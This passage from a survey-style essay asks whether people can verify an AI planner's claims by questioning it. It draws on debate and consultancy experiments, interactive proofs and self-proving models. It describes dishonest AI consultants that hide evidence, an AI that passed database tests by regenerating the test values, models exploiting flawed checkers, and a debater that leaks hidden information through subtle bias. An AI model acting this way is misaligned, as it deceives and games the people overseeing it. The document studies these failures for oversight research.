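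Having another AI do the questioning may not help. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% when it questioned the consultant. Its accuracy also fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after the model read debates, although that drop may be due to chance.

### Believing the adviser, right or wrong

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) let people ask questions in both protocols, so their comparison of one AI with two is cleaner. Their 68 judges assessed claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant, and had reference sources to cite.

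Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. That second average hides two large effects that almost cancel out. Rahman and colleagues break down the consultancies by the consultant's position and the judge's first answer, and adding up their figures gives this:

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
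| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The judges accepted 84% of the consultant's true claims and 63% of its false ones. In an interactive proof, the verifier can accept a false claim at most a third of the time, even before repetition lowers that rate. If a manager accepted claims at the judges' rates and 90% of the planner's claims were true, the manager's acceptance would raise the chance that a claim is true from 90% to only about 92%.

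Questioning the consultant didn't give the judges a reliable sense of when to doubt it. Among judges with mainstream views who started wrong and stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20 points after a consultancy and by 10 after a debate. Rahman and colleagues calculated Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the truth, so lower is better. The judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancies they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering "50%".

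The effect depended on the judges' views. Consultancy reduced the accuracy of judges with mainstream views from 63.4% to about 56%, but raised that of sceptical judges from 59.3% to 64.3%. Sceptical judges did slightly better still with debate, though the difference could be due to chance.

As with Carro's participants, debate mainly kept judges from abandoning right answers. Judges who had given a right answer with low confidence switched to a wrong one 41% of the time after a consultancy and 12% of the time after a debate. Judges corrected wrong answers at much closer rates, and none of those differences was statistically significant. Those who started out very confident corrected somewhat more mistakes after a consultancy than after a debate.

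### Experts who have read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case for training AI on human approval. AI systems at the time were not very good at arguing, so people played the experts. Most of the 19 participants were students on New York University's debate team.

Judges answered questions about science fiction stories that only the experts could read. Experts could reveal short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. In both debates and consultancies, the judge questioned the experts and decided when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

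Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the errors in consultancy to experts who obscured the relevant evidence. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so neither expert could respond to the judge's final reasoning. Anyone who decides when to stop asking questions could make the same mistake.

When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate and consultancy did equally well. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might not yet be good enough at deception or argument for the difference to appear.

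It did appear a year later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used similar stories, with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert. For each turn, the AI drafted 16 arguments and a second copy of the model picked the most convincing. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. In the main test, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were right 78% of the time after consultancies and 88% after debates.

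### Asking questions or reading someone else's

The experiment by Khan and colleagues comes closest to comparing questioning with reading, because they ran each protocol in two versions:

| Version | Who asked questions | What the human judge did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static debate | Nobody | Read the transcript |
| Interactive debate | The human judge | Asked, then decided |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | Read the transcript |
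| Interactive consultancy | The human judge | Asked, then decided |

Judges were exactly as accurate in interactive debates as in static ones. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

The two versions of consultancy did not differ significantly either, and judges were wrong 22% of the time across both. There is slight evidence that asking questions helped. Debate's lead over consultancy was clear in the static versions (p = 0.001) but only just significant in the interactive ones (p = 0.048). Since the two kinds of debate did equally well, interactive consultancy may have been a little better than static consultancy, but chance or a difference in the number of sessions could also explain the difference in p-values.

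In static consultancy, the human judge read a conversation in which GPT-4-Turbo had already questioned the consultant. The comparison is therefore between asking your own questions and reading the answers to another AI's questions. For a manager, this means the result doesn't show that a plain document is as good as a conversation.

Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges fill part of this gap. They varied the length of a consultancy from one round, which included no questions, to six. Accuracy rose with more rounds of consultancy but not with more rounds of debate. Both right and wrong consultants became less convincing as the questions continued, and Khan and colleagues suggest that asking questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant. Longer consultancies also contained more evidence, so the questions may not account for all of the improvement. People may not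 respond the same way, since questions from an AI judge made debates less accurate, while questions from people made no difference.

Reading an AI's explanation has risks too. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 fact-checking study in which AI explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. They also cite an exploratory study of graduate admissions in which deliberating with an AI tool improved people's decisions.

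The four experiments on debate and consultancy have one striking result in common:

| Experiment | Who questioned the debaters | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | The judge | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The judge or nobody | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | The judge | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Nobody | 48.8% | 57.6% |

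Debate leads by about nine or ten points in every row, whether or not the judges could ask questions. The tasks and participants differ so much that the similar gaps may be a coincidence. Still, the pattern suggests that the benefit comes from having an opponent and that questions from the judge add little.

### What the judges failed to find out

Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every session in which a judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, nobody got the key evidence out of a consultant that was arguing for the wrong answer. This figure includes the static version, so some of these failures to get the evidence were GPT-4-Turbo's. In 14% of the failed consultancies, the judge accepted the consultant's answer even though it offered no plausible evidence.

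A typical dishonest consultant quoted real passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that would refute it. Judges often suspected this and asked for contrary evidence. When none came, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding a passage or no such passage existed. A hospital manager who asks whether anything could delay the generator faces the same difficulty, because an honest planner that found no problem and a dishonest one hiding a problem could both answer "nothing that I can find."

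The theory of debate predicts this, since an opponent can produce the missing passage even if the judge doesn't know what to ask for. Debates failed for a different reason, as the AI defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the debates that the judge got wrong. Better AI systems might overcome this weakness.

Genuine quotations mattered a lot to the judges. Of the 16 who answered a questionnaire partway through the project, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. In a separate test with AI judges, accuracy fell when the experts could argue but not quote. Carro's participants had no verified evidence, which may partly explain their much lower final scores, although their questions were also very different.

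A manager is usually better placed than any of these judges, because a manager can compare a planner's answer with the lift company's maintenance log or go and measure the door. The experiments mostly tested whether people can judge an expert by what it chooses to tell them. None gave the judge a prescribed set of random checks, so the results are evidence about ordinary conversation but provide little evidence about how well people would carry out an interactive proof.

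### Persuasion and political opinions

Conversation may also make an AI more persuasive. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with one AI model shifted people's political opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message from it. For another model, the difference was 52%. Lisa Argyle and colleagues, also in 2025, found little or no advantage for dialogue over a single generic message. The effect may therefore depend on the model, the topic or how the conversation goes. A 2026 experiment found that AI could out-persuade even expert humans.

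These results are only indirect evidence about plan review. Changing one's view on taxes is not necessarily a mistake, whereas approving a plan with a fatal flaw is. To learn whether conversation harms a manager's judgement, researchers would need to know whether it raises confidence in bad plans more than in good ones. If it raises confidence in good plans more, a persuasive planner is an advantage. People in opinion studies also have little reason to check what the AI tells them, while a manager is responsible for what happens to the patients.

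Khan and colleagues measured something closer to this. They made their AI experts more persuasive by having them draft more arguments and keep the most convincing. The AI judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. With consultants, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate, because those arguing for wrong answers gained more. Khan and colleagues suggest that the consultants already argued well for right answers, so choosing from more drafts mostly improved their case for wrong ones.

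Michael and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared human experts with GPT-4. If it continues, questioning a single AI will become less reliable as planners improve. Most of these experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so a manager questioning a current planner that is arguing for a bad plan may judge the plan less accurately than the reported results suggest.

### Separating small checks from asking

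A manager who questions a planner breaks the plan into pieces small enough to think about and asks for the evidence on each one. Either step could improve the manager's judgement, but only asking for evidence requires a conversation.

Zhang and colleagues propose a three-group experiment that would separate the effect of questioning from the effect of seeing the plan in small pieces. In a hospital version, every reviewer would decide whether a timetable contains a clash, and half the timetables would contain one. The first group would receive the complete timetable. The second would receive a stack of cards, each showing two transfers that might clash. The third would have to ask the planner for the details of each pair.

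If the third group did no better than the second, the hospital could have the planner print the cards and skip the conversation. The third group might do better because people pay more attention to information they asked for. It might also do worse, since asking takes effort and interrupts the comparison.

The researchers would have to count both missed clashes and sound timetables wrongly rejected, because a reviewer who rejects every timetable never misses a clash. If each reviewer gave one verdict, reliably detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% would take about 356 reviewers in each of three groups. The total of 1,068 is about twice as many people as took part in all of Carro's experiments. Having each reviewer judge several timetables would reduce the number.

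Even a clear result would not show whether people benefit from choosing their own questions, because all the reviewers in the second and third groups would make the same checks. The experiment would also require the planner to give the third group the same facts that appear on the second group's cards. A dishonest planner could word its answers to confuse the reviewer, and measuring that risk would take another group.

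None of the four experiments with human judges has these three groups. Khan and colleagues varied who asked the questions, but their judges had to evaluate a whole transcript either way, so the experiment could not show whether smaller checks would have helped.

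## Can an honest planner answer the questions?

A review that protects against dishonest planners is of little use if honest ones fail it too. IP = PSPACE guarantees completeness, so an honest prover can always succeed, but it puts no limit on how much computation the prover may need. So a real planner can have a good plan and still be unable to answer the manager's first question.

### The cost of the first answer

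To send its first message in sumcheck, the planner must sum the failure polynomial over every combination of the other mishaps. With forty mishaps and messages of 11 numbers, this takes about 6 trillion evaluations. A computer that makes a billion evaluations a second could finish in under two hours. With sixty mishaps, the same computer would need about 200 years, while the manager's work would grow only from 40 rounds to 60.

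A planner can often use the structure of the formula to avoid checking every case. The honest provers in the classical theorems don't use such shortcuts, because the theorems hold without them. *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* suggests that this is why interactive proofs had not caught on as a way to check automated reasoning.

A planner may also have found its plan without computing these sums. It might have searched through timetables, guided by what it learned from earlier moves, and then tested the best one on a million simulated weekends. That would be good evidence that the plan rarely fails, but sumcheck requires exact answers. In the small plan, suppose the planner correctly claims 3 failures but sends 5X + 6 in the second round instead of 5X + 5. The values at 0 and 1 add to 17 instead of 15, so the manager rejects a true claim. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser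 and colleagues (2024) point out that classical proof systems don't guarantee that an "almost honest" prover can convince the verifier.

The effort of answering matters less when the planner already knows something the manager doesn't. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* gives the example of a certificate for an NP claim, which for a planner could be a timetable that took weeks to find. The difficulty is mainly with claims that have no known short certificate.

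### Proofs for planners without magic

In *Delegating Computation* (2017, the full version of a 2008 paper), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum asked what an ordinary computer could prove. They call such provers "muggles", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books, because earlier theory had allowed provers as powerful as Merlin. In their *doubly efficient* proofs, the honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier does much less work than the computation itself would take. Soundness still holds against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power.

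Suppose the planner has calculated the staff hours for the move from a large table of tasks. The calculation is a circuit of additions and multiplications, arranged in layers, and each layer uses the results of the one below:

1. The planner states the final result.
2. The manager turns this into a claim about a polynomial that encodes all the values in the top layer, evaluated at a random point.
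3. That value is a sum over gates in the circuit. The two run sumcheck on the sum, which leaves a similar claim about the layer below.
4. They repeat this until they reach the original table, where the manager can check the last claim without help.

The planner's work depends on the size of the calculation, because the sums cover the gates in a layer rather than every combination of mishaps. For about a million operations in 16 equal layers, the review takes roughly 500 rounds. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) reports that the prover may take longer than the computation by a logarithmic factor, or by only a constant factor in a 2013 version.

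The manager's work grows with the number of layers, so this method saves no work on a simulation in which each of a million steps depends on the one before. Amit and colleagues mention a later result in which a fixed number of rounds is enough for any polynomial-time computation that uses little enough memory.

The manager also needs an exact and compact description of the calculation. Reading a list of a million gates would take about as long as doing the calculation, so the manager has to get the wiring from a short rule, such as "gate k adds gates 2k and 2k + 1 of the layer below". If no such rule exists, the manager can go through the list in advance. But someone still has to write the calculation down, and nobody can do that for a nurse's judgement.

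Doubly-efficient proofs save the manager a long calculation, but they don't make the answer easier for the planner to compute. If an honest planner can compute an answer in polynomial time, so can anyone else with the same program and a similar computer. The planner still can't compute the count for sixty mishaps without a much faster method.

### Solvers that can defend their results

Another approach is to modify a program that already solves hard problems so that it can answer questions about its work. Couillard, Czerner, Esparza and Majumdar did this in *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* for formulas that alternate between "for every" and "for some". Their solver, blic, stores its calculations as binary decision diagrams. They found that these diagrams and the intermediate steps in building them already represent the polynomials that the verifier will ask about, so the prover only has to evaluate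 those polynomials at the verifier's random points.

Given ten minutes per problem, blic solved 96 of 172 competition problems in a category that suits this kind of solver. Three established solvers solved 98, 91 and 87, and the one that solved 98 produced no certificates. The overhead of certification was 2.8 times the solving time, and the chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most about one in 800 million.

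Couillard and colleagues also compared blic with PGBDDQ, a similar solver that writes an ordinary certificate. The table shows the results for the largest version of a domino game they tested, in the case where the formula is true.

| | Interactive proof (blic) | Written certificate (PGBDDQ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to solve and produce the evidence | 25 seconds | 81 minutes |
| Data for the verifier | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB |
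| Time to check | 1 second | 86 minutes |

The comparison somewhat favors blic, because PGBDDQ and its checker run in Python, a slow language, and PGBDDQ's certificates use a bulky text format. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that questioning can have a practical advantage over a document.

On the 53 test problems that *iSMC*, the model checker that builds on this work, could finish within 15 minutes, solving and answering questions together took twice as long on average as solving alone. The verifier never needed more than 3.6 seconds. But the solver was 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that offers no certificates, mainly because *iSMC* doesn't use a standard shortcut that nobody yet knows how to certify directly. A planner that has to defend its results may likewise have to give up some of its best methods.

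*iSMC* can save memory by asking its questions in reverse order, but the guarantee then holds only if the prover forgets the earlier questions. Couillard and colleagues leave open whether modern SAT solvers, which work differently, can also answer questions efficiently.

### Planners that learn to prove

AI planners get most of their abilities from training, so researchers have also tried to train the ability to prove. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced *prover-verifier games* in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). One neural network, the verifier, tries to find the right answer. The other, the prover, tries to convince the verifier of a particular answer, right or wrong. The researchers hope the networks will develop a way of proving claims that works well in practice, even if nobody can show that it is sound.

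Anil and colleagues proved that the game has bad solutions if the prover chooses its strategy first. For instance, the prover could send the same message for true and false claims, and the verifier would learn nothing from it.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day extended the games to several rounds of questions. They proved that valid interactive proofs correspond to solutions in which the verifier chooses its strategy first and the prover then responds as well as it can. Finding such a solution means reducing the verifier's worst-case error, which is much harder than reducing its average error. Their experiments used simpler training methods that may not find such a solution.

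In their first test, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points each were the same. The researchers limited the verifier so that it could not solve every case alone. When it could question one prover, it learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly, but it did not improve when the prover could send only one message. The difference is partly due to the task, which suits questioning because the verifier can pick a point in one graph and ask for the matching point in the other.

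In the second test, GPT-4o, as the prover, tried to convince the smaller GPT-4o-mini, as the verifier, that Python programs did what their descriptions required. Half the programs contained a subtle bug. The two best protocols, which let the verifier question one or two provers, improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. But a change to the training method also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so the gain may be due less to the questioning than it seems.

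To build self-proving models, Amit and colleagues train only the prover. A person writes the verifier and proves that it is sound. A model is β-self-proving if, on a question drawn from a given distribution, it has probability at least β of convincing the verifier that its answer is right. If the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability at most s, the model must be right with probability at least β − s.

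A model can be right without being able to prove it. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is 12, and a model can prove this by showing that 12 divides both numbers and that 84 − 2 × 36 = 12. Any number that divides both 84 and 36 must then also divide 12. If the model answers 12 but offers 2 × 84 − 3 × 36 as proof, the verifier has to reject the answer because that expression equals 60. According to Paper Notes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, the best training method produced a model that could prove its answers to 96% of such problems.

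Soundness holds for every question and every prover, but the model's ability to prove its answers is only an average over questions. A planner trained on ordinary hospital moves might prove almost all its claims about those moves and almost none about a move in a building with an unusual layout. The manager would be protected from false claims in both cases but would get very little use from the planner in the second.

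Training also needs examples of successful proofs. An efficient honest prover can supply them if one exists. Otherwise, researchers can sometimes choose a solution and its proof first, then construct a problem to match. The model can also practise against the verifier and learn from the attempts that pass, but some of its early attempts have to pass.

Zhang and colleagues consider self-proving models closer to their own work than prover-verifier games, which have mainly been used to make a model's outputs easier to check during training. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) cites self-proving models and turns to evaluating whole models. Shu and colleagues' results show that general-purpose models are still unreliable provers.

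### Right for reasons it cannot explain

Hammond and Adam-Day imagine an AI that can solve every programming task it receives, but in an "inscrutable" way. A planner could have the same problem. Suppose it recommends moving the intensive care patients before noon because of faint patterns in the records of thousands of earlier moves. The advice is good, but it depends on millions of learned numbers, and the planner can't explain it in steps a manager could check.

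A doubly-efficient proof could still show that the planner's network produced this recommendation from these records, because running a network is a layered calculation with an exact description. The proof would rule out tampering, but it would not show that the recommendation is good.

The planner's track record is more useful, but it is also only an average. Amit and colleagues give the example of a student who gets an answer from a model that scores 90% on algebra tests. The student can't tell from the score whether this particular answer is right.

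Asking the planner to explain itself may not help either. It could invent a plausible argument that has little to do with how it reached the recommendation, and an argument broken into small steps may contain a flaw that nobody can find.

### Rejecting good plans or signing unproved ones

Suppose a planner submits 100 plans, of which 90 are good. It can prove 60 of the good ones, and the verifier catches every attempt to prove a bad one. A manager who signs only proved plans turns down 30 good ones. Of the 40 unproved plans, 10 (25%) are bad, compared with 10% of all plans. Most unproved plans are still good, but the lack of a proof is a reason to be more cautious.

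*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a strict way to learn to check arguments. Its algorithm starts with a list of possible checking rules, keeps those that fit a set of correct examples, and accepts an argument only if all the remaining rules accept it. As long as the right rule is on the list, the algorithm never accepts a faulty argument, but it rejects some correct ones. Amit and colleagues are similarly strict about high-risk settings. If the verifier rejects an answer, they say the user should ask the model again or find a better model.

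The best argument for a strict rule against signing unproven plans is that a dishonest planner can always claim that its plan is good but unprovable. If the manager signs plans on that claim, a planner with a bad plan has no reason to attempt a proof, and soundness no longer protects anyone. A strict rule also gives the planner's developers a reason to make it better at proving.

However, a manager who rejects an unproved plan usually has to choose another unproved plan, perhaps one written by a colleague. Staying in the old building has risks too. Hammond and Adam-Day also see a practical need to go beyond formal proof, because many tasks are impractical or impossible to specify formally. They hope that verifiers that learn how to check will extend to such tasks, but warn that their methods do not yet guarantee safety.

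Which side is right depends on the stakes. If 25% of unproved plans are bad, signing one is worthwhile on average only if the harm from a bad plan is less than three times the benefit of a good one. That may be true of a change to the porters' rota, but it is very unlikely for a plan that could cut the power to a ventilator. The 25% figure also assumes an honest planner, and a dishonest one could make the unproved plans much worse. The manager could therefore insist on proof for the power supply and rely on the planner's judgement for the order in which the wards move, provided the staff can stop the move if something goes wrong.

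## Is the claim that gets checked the one that matters?

If the planner proves its claim about the power supply and the manager carries out every check correctly, the manager can be confident that this one precise claim is true. The claim that the plan is good is much larger, and soundness covers only the part of it that someone has written down.

### A side effect with no variable

For the plan with forty possible mishaps, the planner claims that exactly 1,100 of the 1.1 trillion combinations cut the power to a ventilator, and proves it with sumcheck. If all combinations are equally likely, the failure rate is one in a billion.

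The plan also puts the diesel generator directly below the air intake of the intensive care unit. Whenever the generator runs, carbon monoxide flows into the ward. None of the forty variables describes the air, so the failure formula counts these cases as successes. More questions about the formula would not reveal the problem, because the planner's answers are all true.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the claim that gets checked in software can differ from the one that matters. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they have written down, and the *model gap* is the difference between the real world and the model used for checking. In the paper's main example, an AI asked to speed up a database made it six times as fast by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them. It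 passed every test because nobody had thought to write down that a database must keep the data its users give it.

The manager can add a variable for the exhaust, but no proof inside the larger model can show whether that model is complete. A competing AI could point out the exhaust only if the rules let it challenge the model as well as the plan. Krentsel and colleagues make a similar point about adding more automated reviewers, which check the plan against the same incomplete documents.

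The planner may also be wrong about the world. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that an AI with a flawed model of its environment can pass verification within that model and still cause a catastrophe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models among its research goals, but notes that they are still hard to build.

In some narrow domains, the claim that gets checked is the one that matters. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and a proof that it adds every pair correctly leaves no doubt about its arithmetic, though it doesn't show whether the circuit overheats.

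### Questions nobody thought to ask

A manager who hasn't thought about exhaust won't ask for a proof about it. People often discover what they want only when something goes wrong. Krentsel and colleagues imagine a company whose AI pays out its first large refund before the company realises it wants a human to approve such refunds.

Supporters of dialogue reply that conversation can bring such questions up, and some evidence supports them. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about matters such as which articles they would like to read. The answers often predicted people's later choices better than instructions people wrote themselves, and participants said the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), 63% of the 169 preferences that participants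 rated came from seeing something on the screen rather than from what they already had in mind. But dialogue can miss a lot. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), no model recovered more than 54% of a simulated user's preferences.

Discovering a question is also different from verifying the answer. If the planner asks where the generator's exhaust should go, the manager has learned something useful, even if the planner is dishonest. But the planner's assurance that the exhaust will blow away from the building is another claim to check. Discovery also has no soundness guarantee, because a dishonest planner can raise ten harmless concerns and leave out the exhaust, and the manager has no random check that would show the list is incomplete.

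An experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that helpful questions can even make people check less. In it, 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with recommendations from an AI assistant. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each participant saw one correct response and two that broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

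| | Assistant asked nothing | Assistant asked questions first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a flawed response unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Mean time spent reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Acceptance rose by about as much for flawed responses as for correct ones, so the questions made people more willing to accept a plan but no better at telling good plans from bad ones. Participants who had answered questions accepted 60% of the flawed responses when the flaw concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another topic. A manager whom the planner has asked about the generator may therefore be less likely to notice that it is in the wrong place. The effect may come partly from the responses themselves, since they followed the preferences people had just stated.

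### Claims with no settled answer

Some questions about a plan, such as whether it is fair to move the oldest patients last, have no agreed answer. Zhang and colleagues exclude these contested judgments from their guarantees because their theorems apply only to claims that are definitely true or false. A 5% limit on accepting false claims is meaningless if nobody can say what would make the claim false.

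The planner can replace such a question with one that has an answer. Suppose one plan makes 100 patients wait ten minutes each, and another makes a single patient wait six hours. The totals are 1,000 minutes and 360 minutes, so the planner can prove that the second plan involves less waiting. The proof doesn't settle the actual dispute, which is whether total waiting time is the right measure. A manager who sees "proved optimal" may not notice that the planner already made the moral choice by picking that measure.

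The manager could instead ask whether the hospital's ethics committee would approve, treating the committee as an oracle. That question may have a definite answer, but another committee might answer differently, so someone with authority still has to decide whose judgement counts.

### Twenty chances to pass

A soundness guarantee covers a single review, so the risk grows when a planner keeps submitting false plans. If each has a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of twenty independent submissions will pass.

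Ordinary revision creates this situation. The manager rejects a plan, the planner changes it and submits it again, and they continue until a version passes. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, compare this to p-hacking, in which a researcher repeats an analysis until it gives a significant result. They prove that if attempt t has at least a probability c_t of wrongly passing, whatever happened before, then the chance of a wrong pass within T attempts is at least

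1 − e^(−(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T)).

If each false plan independently has a 5% chance of passing review, the chance that at least one of twenty passes is at least 63%. If the sum of these chances grows without limit as the planner keeps submitting false plans, one will eventually get through.

The planner can also learn from rejections what the reviewer looks for. This doesn't weaken a sound protocol with fresh random questions, but it can weaken an informal review. *Odds Law* (2026) draws the same distinction between proof checkers, whose error bound doesn't depend on how the prover was chosen, and learned judges, which can become less reliable as provers adapt to them.

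Training a planner on reviewers' verdicts repeats the process on a much larger scale. The planner produces thousands of plans, and training reinforces whatever led to approval. Suppose that early in training only 1% of its plans are good, and that reviewers approve 95% of good plans and 5% of bad ones. About 84% of the approved plans would be bad. But reviewers would still be 19 times as likely to approve a good plan as a bad one, so training can improve the planner if their mistakes are random.

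Mistakes that follow a pattern are much more dangerous. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which models trained against faulty checking programs. When a checker wrongly rewarded the word "python", the model's success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model learned to pad its answers with extra citations. The flawed checker's score reached 0.974, while the true score ended at 0.692, slightly below its starting value.

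These experiments used programs as reviewers, but people's blind spots also follow patterns. Training on evaluators' ratings can have a similar effect. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), such training raised the share of responses with the top rating to more than 80% and made misleading language more common.

### An error budget for the whole series

The manager can set an *error budget*, a maximum probability of ever accepting a false plan, and divide it among all the submissions. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) compares ways of doing this for AI systems that lose their certification and apply again. Allowing a new 5% each time gives no protection over the whole series. If the allowance instead starts at 2.5% and halves with each submission, the total risk never exceeds 5%, even if the submissions are not independent.

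How much work this takes depends on the type of check. Sumcheck on the plan with forty mishaps accepts a false count with probability below 2 × 10^-16, so the chance of accepting any of a million false submissions is below 2 × 10^-10. Random spot checks take far more work. For the conference schedule with 100 requirements and a 90% chance of doing each check correctly, the organiser would need 409 passes for the first submission and 1,865 for the twentieth.

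A less strict method, *alpha-investing*, adds to the budget each time a plan is approved. It limits, roughly, the expected share of approvals that are wrong, not the chance of at least one wrong approval. That could be acceptable for changes to the porters' rota, but not for plans where one wrong approval could kill a patient. deVadoss tested these methods only on simulated data.

Cho and Sun suggest keeping one running evidence value across all revisions. Their method compares each version's score with the scores of earlier failures that had looked good. A hospital would need a collection of bad plans that had looked convincing. The guarantee would fail if the planner's new mistakes were more convincing than the old ones.

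A budget also has to stay with the planner, because a planner that can split one plan into several or start again under another name gets a new budget each time. deVadoss proposes a single budget for the whole company, which works only if the reviewer knows which company is behind each submission.

### What else the conversation conveys

A planner can tell the truth, get the right verdict and still use the conversation for another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of an AI that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but uses true evidence chosen to also suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which is not the question under debate.

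The mathematical version uses a form of doubly-efficient debate that goes through a computation one step per round. One AI estimates the probability of each step's result, and the other can challenge estimates that are too far off. The first AI also knows a hidden yes-or-no fact. It adds a small amount Δ to every estimate if the fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. When Δ is small enough, an honest opponent almost never has grounds to object, and the verdict hardly changes. But over T rounds, the information the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it levels off.

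Information about the hidden fact leaks slowly in this model. With the paper's constants, the guarantee that the verdict hardly changes applies only when Δ is below 1/2,400. By a rough calculation, if every step is close to a coin toss, an observer who knew what to look for could guess the hidden fact about 80% of the time after a million rounds. An AI arguing in ordinary language has much more freedom, because it can choose which true facts to mention. Holland and colleagues measure how much information reaches the judge, not whether the judge's beliefs change.

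They also offer a partial remedy, which lets the opponent challenge the average error over a window of many rounds. The window must be longer than 256 rounds before this is guaranteed to catch any bias small enough to fall under the guarantee about the verdict. The remedy catches only biases that stay in the same direction, and longer windows mean more work for the verifier.

The planner has similar freedom in choosing the plan. If a thousand timetables meet every requirement, it can pick the one that favours a particular ambulance company and honestly prove that the timetable is valid.

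A stricter proposal keeps people out of the conversation. A trusted program questions the planner inside a sealed system, and only the program's verdict comes out. To get a whole plan, the manager asks for the first valid plan in alphabetical order. The program works it out one character at a time by making the planner prove which openings can lead to a valid plan. Only one plan fits this description, so the planner cannot favour the ambulance company.

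The planner can still steer the manager towards other questions by refusing to prove some true claims. It could also signal through how long it takes to answer, although a fixed waiting time would prevent that. A more serious drawback is that a sealed planner cannot warn anyone about the exhaust. The first valid plan in alphabetical order is also arbitrary in every respect that nobody has formalised, so it could easily have a side effect that a helpful planner would have avoided.

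### What a narrow proof rules out

Defenders of formal proof accept that it cannot cover everything. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that, in computer security, formal verification cannot remove every risk but can eliminate entire classes of flaws. Similarly, if the model of the hospital's wiring is right, the proof about the forty mishaps means that nobody has to search 1.1 trillion combinations for hidden power failures. The staff can spend that time walking around the site to look for what the model leaves out.

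This is a good reply as long as the manager remembers how narrow the claim is. Krentsel and colleagues warn that a proof based on a misstated requirement "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively". The verdict could list the forty mishaps and the one kind of harm it covers, instead of calling the plan safe, so that a nurse reading it might notice that it doesn't mention the air.
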